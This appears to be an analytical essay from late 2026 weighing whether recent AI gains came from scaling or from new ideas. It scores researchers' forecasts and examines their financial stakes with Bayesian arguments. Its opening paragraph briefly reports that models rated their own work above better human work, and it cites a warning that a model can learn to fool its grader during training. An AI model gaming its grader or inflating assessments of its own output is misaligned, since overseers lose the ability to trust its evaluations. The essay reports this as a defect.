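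Several of the faults Hong found resemble those the speakers named. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, much like the coding agents Karpathy described, which kept to the usual method. They also relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A value function that worked well on open-ended tasks would help with that, since a researcher needs to notice when an approach is going badly. The models also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a serious defect if laboratories use models to grade other models during RL, and Karpathy had warned that a model can learn to fool its grader during training.

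Two other tests support the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as self-distillation, the method that helped a model learn programming while forgetting less. The models had never seen the recent paper on it. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human authors' gain. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether a model gets better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly. The results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 didn't exist yet, so this finding may be out of date.

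The workplace result may reflect missing information rather than poor generalization. An Epoch AI employee has spent months learning what colleagues consider a good chart or an interesting question, and a model that starts with a written brief may not have that information. Amodei and Patel had disagreed about the same issue in the case of an AI video editor.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and asks human evaluators whether a paying client would accept the results. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the test came out and that Claude Fable 5 later succeeded at 15.8%, which means it still failed at most of them.

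### What produced the gains

Laboratories disclose little about why a new model is better. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", a list that covers most of the work of developing a model. Latent Space calls it the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers, and describes its design as "lightly looped". A looped network passes data through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token, so it can do more computing without more parameters. If that description is right, OpenAI changed both the design and the scale in the same model.

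DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because the company built R1, which reasons before answering, on the same pretrained network as its ordinary model V3. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. The extra training was probably cheap, as RL had been for the related model R1-Zero. GPT-4.5 scores about 8 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, after what Chen described as an order-of-magnitude increase in computing. In early 2025, then, a laboratory could gain nearly as much from a little RL as from a very large pretraining run.

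Those 6.6 points aren't due to RL alone, because R1 also writes far more before it answers. Test-time compute has grown a great deal since. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for competing systems, and took 45 minutes per task on average, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026). Part of its lead may therefore come from using more compute on each question. Other gains come from the software around a model, as on ARC-AGI-3, or from running many copies at once. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better supporting software than it had given the old ones, so the models don't account for all of the sixfold rise it measured.

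Even someone with access to the laboratories' records couldn't divide up the credit in a single correct way, because the effect of each ingredient depends on the others. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems, and more pretraining alone would raise this to 20%, RL alone to 30%, and both together to 70%. If we add pretraining first, it contributes 10 points and RL contributes 50. If we add it second, it contributes 40 points and RL contributes 20. OpenAI made a similar point when it released GPT-4.5, predicting that models with more pretraining would be a stronger foundation for reasoning.

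Epoch AI's two trend lines don't settle the question either. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line reflects everything that changed after early 2025, such as larger clusters, better data and new designs. The lines show that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but not how much of the acceleration those models caused.

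Whether the record favors scaling or new ideas also depends on which statement is being tested. In November 2024 the question was whether larger pretraining runs would be enough. o1 was barely two months old and still counted as a new idea, and most later results support the people who thought pretraining alone would not be enough. By late 2025 reasoning and RL were well known. Predictions made then that known methods would soon stop yielding much have held up poorly, because laboratories scaled up those methods and models improved faster than before. Sutskever made a version of both claims, though he withdrew the second within days.

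Amodei can attribute all this to his "Big Blob of Compute", since he had always counted RL as part of it. Hassabis can say that a looped design or a better memory is the sort of advance he was waiting for, though neither looks as important as the Transformer. A laboratory could distinguish between these explanations by training one model with the methods of 2024 and the computing power of 2026, and another with the methods of 2026 and the computing power of 2024. The first run alone would be very expensive and produce an obsolete model, so no company has much reason to try the experiment.

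### Frozen weights and better notes

No leading developer has announced a public model whose weights change as people use it. Altman said that GPT-5 doesn't learn continuously after release, and the same seems true of the models of December 2026. Models have improved at handling notes and context. When a long session in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, filled the context window, earlier models had to compress everything into a summary and could lose the reason a repair had failed. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep running notes and search the earlier windows for details it didn't write down.

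GPT-6 Astra also makes better use of very long contexts. OpenAI tests this by hiding eight similar requests in a long conversation and asking for a particular one. With between about 500,000 and a million tokens of text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. Amodei described learning through long contexts as an engineering problem. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its weights, which suggests how far this approach can go. It is still unknown whether it can go far enough for a job that takes years to learn, and the board-game results of July are a reason for doubt.

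### How the predictions stand

LeCun's argument about compounding errors has held up worst. By his formula, a model that averages one fatal error per 10,000 tokens has less than one chance in 20,000 of finishing a 100,000-token answer without one. Yet GPT-6 Astra works for around 40 minutes at a time on a test of ordinary computer tasks and earns 72.6% of the available credit. Models must be catching many of their own mistakes. LeCun's broader claim, that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI, doesn't depend on this argument and remains open.

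Most of the other forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived, and several leave out what would count as success.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, November 2024 | "There is no wall" | Too vague to score, though benchmark progress sped up |
| Ilya Sutskever, December 2024 | Pretraining "as we know it" will end | Too vague to score; OpenAI still credited pretraining in September 2026 |
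| Gary Marcus, February 2025 | OpenAI will turn from pure scaling to a mixture of methods | Right |
| Yann LeCun, May 2025 | Scaling language models alone won't reach human-level AI | Open; depends on whether RL and added software count as scaling |
| Yann LeCun, September 2025 | Compounding errors doom models that predict one token at a time | Wrong as stated |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade until agents can work like an employee | Too distant; no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees |
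| Rafael Rafailov, October 2025 | Current paradigms won't reach AGI at any scale | Too vague to score without a list of what counts as current |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 25, 2025 | 5 to 20 years until a system learns as well as a person | Too distant; the period begins in late 2030, and his company has released no model |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 28, 2025 | Current methods will keep improving, but "something important" will be missing | First half right so far; second half too vague to score |
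| Demis Hassabis, December 2025 | AGI in 5 to 10 years, after one or two more breakthroughs | Too distant; in October 2026 he shortened it to 2 to 3 years |
| Shane Legg, December 2025 | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 | Too early; one outcome can't refute a 50% forecast |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | About even odds of a "country of geniuses" in one to three years, and 90% within ten | Too early; the period begins in February 2027 |
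| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | Good chance that Anthropic solves continual learning in a year or two | Not announced; due by February 2028 |

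## What the speakers stood to gain and what they did

Most of the researchers who said that AGI needed new ideas worked for, or later founded, companies that would profit if investors believed them. Most of those who defended scaling had a similar financial interest.

A neolab is a heavily funded AI company whose founders left large laboratories to pursue research before products. No neolab can outspend OpenAI or Google. If the company with the biggest computer always wins, investors have little reason to back a neolab, but if an undiscovered idea matters more, a team of 50 might overtake a company of thousands. A company raising money for data centers, however, needs investors to believe that bigger computers will keep producing better AI.

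The Bytepawn blog post *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* compares interviews with Sutskever, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, and describes the three men as "shaped by the positions they occupy". People can also choose roles that suit what they already believe.

### SSI's first $3 billion

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to release nothing before it. Five months later, Reuters published his remark that pretraining had plateaued. He therefore had a stake in whether scaling was enough before he made any of the statements discussed here.

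SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, then $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had invested by then, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025).

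Investors could have accepted that valuation without thinking Sutskever was probably right. Suppose they expected SSI to be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. A 3.2% chance of success would justify a price of $32 billion. Investors would want better odds to make up for years of waiting, but the chance could still be far below 50%.

In the November 2025 interview, Patel asked how SSI could tell which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer without the computers its rivals had. Sutskever answered that SSI had more computing for research than people might expect from the $3 billion it had raised. Other companies had raised much more, he said, but they used a lot of their computing to serve customers. He added that they also needed engineers and salespeople, and that their researchers had to spend time on product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI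 was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said such companies had to divide their computing among many more projects and kinds of data.

The arithmetic can support his argument if SSI already knows which line of research to pursue. If OpenAI divided $5.5 billion a year equally among ten lines, each would get $550 million, less than the $750 million a year that SSI could spend on a single line for four years. But if SSI also had ten candidates, it would have $75 million a year for each, and a larger company could quickly move money to whichever project looked best.

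As head of SSI, which had $3 billion, Sutskever also needed investors to accept this argument. He had no product to show them, and when Patel asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer would "reveal itself".

Sutskever, however, told Patel that he had turned down an offer from Meta to buy SSI while it was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. Gross, who was then chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever said the move brought Gross a lot of money in the near term and that nobody else from SSI followed.

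Two founders who knew SSI's research made opposite choices. Sutskever's refusal suggests he believed in the company, although he may also have wanted to stay independent or keep control. Gross's departure is only weak evidence against SSI, because someone can believe in a long shot and still prefer a guaranteed reward.

### NVIDIA's investment and the missing model

On July 27, 2026, SSI and NVIDIA announced a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). SSI expected the increase to take 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). NVIDIA also bought a stake in SSI, but neither company disclosed the price. One person briefed on the deal told Reuters it was $5 billion, according to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s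 AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026).

Sources disagree about how much SSI has raised. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives "more than $7 billion", citing the data company PitchBook, while FutureSearch adds up the three rounds and gets about $8 billion. The higher figure is probably closer, because Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion, which matches the first two rounds, and a third round of $5 billion would bring the total to $8 billion. But that total relies on an anonymous report of NVIDIA's share.

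Sutskever had told Patel that SSI had enough computing to prove its ideas, and eight months later he was taking ten times as much. The claim and the expansion are compatible. He had also said in the interview that much more computing helps anyone who wants to build the best possible system, so he may have proved an idea on a small computer and then needed a large one to develop it. Or the small experiments may have been inconclusive, and SSI may have needed the larger computer to find out whether the idea worked. SSI published no results, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

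NVIDIA knew more than most investors because, according to the announcement, it made the deal after "obtaining rare access" to SSI's research. But NVIDIA sells the chips SSI needs, so it may get much of its money back. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion on NVIDIA systems that cost $2 billion to make, NVIDIA would have acquired its stake for a net $2 billion. This saving disappears if another customer would have bought the same systems at full price. Either way, NVIDIA can profit from selling chips to SSI even if Sutskever's idea fails.

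A month later, on August 26, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first language model by early the following week. Globes also reported speculation that SSI had built a model whose weights changed as it read, which would have publicly addressed the complaint about frozen weights. But SSI had still released no model, product or paper by November 14, when FutureSearch (2026) estimated a 5% chance of any release or public research demonstration before the end of the year.

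SSI's silence is only slight evidence that its research has failed, because the founders promised silence from the beginning. Suppose there was an 80% chance that SSI would have published nothing by now if it had a working method, and a 95% chance if it didn't. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that SSI had a working method should then lower that to about 46%.

Sutskever had given some reason to expect an earlier release. He told Patel that he might abandon the plan to go straight to superintelligence if the research took too long, or because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) confirms that the interview appeared on November 25, 2025. FutureSearch's timeline wrongly places it in July 2026, which makes the remark look like a change of plan around the time of NVIDIA's investment. He was already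 open to an earlier release eight months before the deal, so his remark was little evidence of whether a launch was near.

### Researchers who spoke before founding companies

LeCun made his statements in May, July and September 2025, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In November he announced that he was leaving, and went on to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop the kind of world models he had recommended. When he criticized language models in April 2026, he was therefore also criticizing his company's competitors. But he had worked on video prediction for almost 20 years, so the company can't be the reason he held the view.

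While at Meta, LeCun criticized a technology on which his employer was spending heavily, which could have weakened his influence there. But he also led research into an alternative, and that work would have looked less valuable if language models had been enough. He therefore had a reputational interest in this view well before he had a company.

David Silver's move was similar. He and Sutton published *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025, when Silver was still at DeepMind. He later founded Ineffable Intelligence. The venture capital firm Sequoia used the essay's central idea to describe the company, introducing it in an episode of its podcast, *Training Data*, as "A Superlearner for the Age of Experience". Silver may have left DeepMind because he believed the essay, or he may have already had a company in mind when he wrote it, and the order of events is consistent with either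 explanation.

Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. He now has a commercial reason to call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", as he does in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, which introduces the company. But his general position is decades older than Oak Lab, and other researchers can test his proposed cure, an algorithm called continual backprop. Sequoia also has a financial interest in the wider debate, since it has invested in SSI.

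Rafailov's case is less clear because he already worked at Thinking Machines Lab when he said in October 2025 that current paradigms would not reach AGI at any scale, and the company stood to gain if investors agreed. But it has since agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of NVIDIA computing systems, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. NVIDIA also made what it called a significant investment in the company. The deployment fits Rafailov's argument, since he wanted developers to train large networks on different tasks.

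### Companies that were buying data centers

The defenders of scaling had more money at stake. On September 22, 2025, NVIDIA (2025) and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of data centers. NVIDIA planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into use. FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's computing in 2028 is 0.29 gigawatts, less than 3% of OpenAI's plan. If investors had concluded that more computing would do little for AI, it would have been very hard for OpenAI to finance the plan.

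When Altman said in November 2024 that there was no wall, he was defending the product his company was selling to investors. At the launch of GPT-5, he told reporters that the model lacked something important, the ability to learn after release. His commercial interests can't easily explain that admission, because it was poor advertising for a new flagship. But he risked little by making it, since anyone could discover this limitation, and a missing ability gives investors a reason to fund the next model. His admission is therefore better evidence about GPT-5 than about whether AGI requires such learning.

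Amodei said that he wrote down the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis in 2017, while at OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic. If so, his view predates his present stake, as LeCun's and Sutton's views predate theirs. But his company now depends on customers and investors expecting better models, so he may give more weight to evidence that such models are coming. He has also said things that were unhelpful to Anthropic. In 2024 he conceded that scaling could stop at any time, and by September 2026 he was saying the industry needed to slow down.

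Hassabis's position, that AGI probably needs both scaling and one or two breakthroughs, suits DeepMind particularly well. Google has the computers for scaling, and DeepMind has a long record of research into new ideas. Alphabet would also gain from its investment in SSI if Sutskever found the breakthrough first. So Hassabis had little reason to favor scaling alone or new ideas alone, but he did have reason to tell the public that both of his company's strengths mattered.

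Spending on data centers is weaker evidence for scaling than it appears. OpenAI, SSI and Thinking Machines all planned to use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, which can train a larger language model, run more reinforcement learning or test a new algorithm. Buying them shows that a laboratory expects more computing power to be useful, which nearly everyone accepts, but not that it expects current methods to be enough for AGI.

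A very efficient new method would be a greater threat. Sutton and Javed want to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. If they succeeded, some of the largest data centers might be unnecessary. Companies planning those data centers have a financial reason to doubt that Sutton and Javed will succeed, but that doesn't make success more likely.

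### How much an interested statement should change a belief

A claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it. A roofer who tells a homeowner that the roof leaks would earn money from the repair, but the roof may still leak. The important question is whether the roofer would have said the same about a sound roof.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI needs a new idea. A founder whose company depends on this claim would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false. After hearing the founder make it, the listener should believe it with probability

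0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

The statement raises the listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to 56%. Suppose instead that the speaker would lose money if people believed the claim. The speaker might make it with probability 0.5 if it were true, because they would be tempted to keep quiet, and 0.1 if it were false. The statement would then raise the listener's confidence from 50% to 83%.

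These probabilities are invented, but they show that the ratio matters more than how often someone speaks. The founder is more likely to make the claim whether or not it is true, but the founder's statement is weaker evidence for it. The founder is only about 1.3 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false (0.9 against 0.7), while the other speaker is five times as likely (0.5 against 0.1).

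A motive can make a statement uninformative without making it evidence for the opposite. If a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a founder would make it with probability 0.9 whether it was true or false, hearing the founder make it should leave the listener at 50%. The listener would have reason to go lower only if the founder were more likely to make the claim when it was false, and a financial interest alone doesn't imply that.

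The same rule applies to people who profit from scaling. If Altman would almost always deny that scaling had hit a wall, his denial barely changes the odds that it had. The models OpenAI released afterward are much better evidence, because their results did not depend on what he wanted investors to think.

### Four tests

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a particular speaker, but four questions help estimate them. Did the speaker hold the view before gaining a stake in it? Does the statement go against the speaker's interest? Has the speaker made a sacrifice that makes sense mainly if the view is sincere? And can other people check the claim?

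| Speaker | View before the stake? | Against interest? | Costly act? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Not in public | No | Refused Meta's offer | Not yet; SSI keeps its method secret |
| Karpathy | Unclear | Neither for nor against | None known | Partly; he gave examples and a rough date |
| Rafailov | Unclear | No | None known | Partly; others could try his training scheme |
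| LeCun | Yes | Partly, while at Meta | Left Meta | Partly; models can test his argument about errors |
| Sutton | Yes, by decades | Not since founding Oak Lab | Worked outside the mainstream for decades | Partly; others can test continual backprop |
| Silver | Before his company, but not before his career in RL | Not since founding Ineffable Intelligence | Left DeepMind | Partly; his agents would have to outperform others |
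| Altman, on "no wall" | No | No | Plans for vast data centers, partly with NVIDIA's money | Too vague |
| Altman, on GPT-5 | Unclear | Somewhat | None | Yes for GPT-5; no for what AGI requires |
| Amodei | Yes, by his own account | No, though his call to slow down was | Built a company around the view | Yes, partly through dated forecasts |
| Hassabis | Unclear | Neither for nor against | None specific to this view | Partly; he gave dates but did not define a breakthrough |

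None of the speakers does well on all four tests. Of those who said something was missing, Karpathy perhaps had the least to gain. In October 2025 he was running Eureka Labs, an education company, and was not asking investors to fund a rival to OpenAI. A long wait for AGI might make teaching people seem more worthwhile, but that incentive is mild compared with that of SSI, which depends on a new method.

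Sutskever does worst on the test of timing. He championed scaling in his 2014 talk, and his earlier interview with Patel, given while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, has a section headed "New ideas are overrated". A skeptic could say he changed his mind when he needed to raise money, but the public record would look the same if he had first come to doubt pretraining in private and then founded SSI because of those doubts. The test therefore counts against anyone who acts on a belief before announcing it.

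It is also too generous to people who never change their minds. LeCun's and Sutton's views predate their new companies, but they also predate the models of 2025, so neither can explain them. Sutskever's change of mind could reflect something he learned, although it also came with a new financial interest.

The speakers' sacrifices have a similar limitation. Sutskever's refusal of Meta's money and Silver's departure from DeepMind are good evidence that they believe in their projects, but Amodei's decision to build a company around large models is equally good evidence that he believes in his. They can't all be completely right, so sincerity is weak evidence that a view is correct. Founders can also take a large risk without thinking success is likely, because a successful company would make them very rich and influential.

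It matters most whether a claim can be checked, because then readers don't have to trust the speaker. Baker had an interest in making SSI look close to a launch, but his claim had a deadline that has since passed, so nobody had to examine his motives for long. Sutskever's claim that he has a promising approach to generalization has no deadline. SSI could make it checkable without revealing the method by letting independent researchers test whether its system learns unfamiliar skills with less practice than other models.

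### How many independent opinions there were

Agreement among several people is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose five founders each said that AGI needed a new idea, and that the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 apply to each. Five independent judgments would move a listener from 50% to 78%, but if four of the founders were repeating the fifth, the listener should stop at 56%. It would take seven such founders, all independent, to provide more evidence than the one speaker in the earlier example who spoke against their own interest.

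Patel is an obvious source of overlap because he interviewed Sutskever, Karpathy, Sutton and Amodei and raised learning on the job with several of them. Sutskever began discussing the subject by telling Patel, "I believe you have advocated for continual learning more than other people". Patel has kept returning to it. The podcast catalog StationLM lists an August 2026 episode called "8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning".

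Patel's questions could have made the speakers seem to agree more than they did. A guest who would otherwise have talked about robots or energy may spend 20 minutes on continual learning because Patel keeps asking about it. Listeners then hear about the same missing ability in one interview after another, partly because Patel chose the subject.

Amodei doubted that models needed continual learning, Sutskever put generalization first, and Sutton would not start from a language model. These disagreements suggest that the guests brought their own opinions rather than simply giving the host the answer he wanted.

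The AAAI panel, Altman, Rafailov and Legg also identified the gap when Patel wasn't interviewing them. They could all have followed the same public discussion, but Patel's interviews can't explain all of the agreement.

Altman, Sutskever, Karpathy and Amodei had all worked at OpenAI, and Hassabis, Legg and Silver had all worked at DeepMind. Sutton and Silver wrote their essay together, so it should count as one judgment rather than two. The speakers' companies also shared investors. NVIDIA invested in SSI and Thinking Machines and planned to invest in OpenAI, and Alphabet, which owned DeepMind, invested in SSI.

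Former colleagues may agree because they saw the same experiments. Those experiments may have been sound, but a listener should count them as evidence only once, however many people describe them.

The most independent support comes from people who noticed the same problem for different reasons. Altman was describing a limitation of his own product, Karpathy had watched coding agents fail on his program, and the AAAI panel was reviewing the whole field. None of them needed SSI to succeed. Their statements make it fairly certain that the models of 2025 did not learn from experience after release. They are much weaker evidence that a model must do so to become an AGI, which Amodei disputed.
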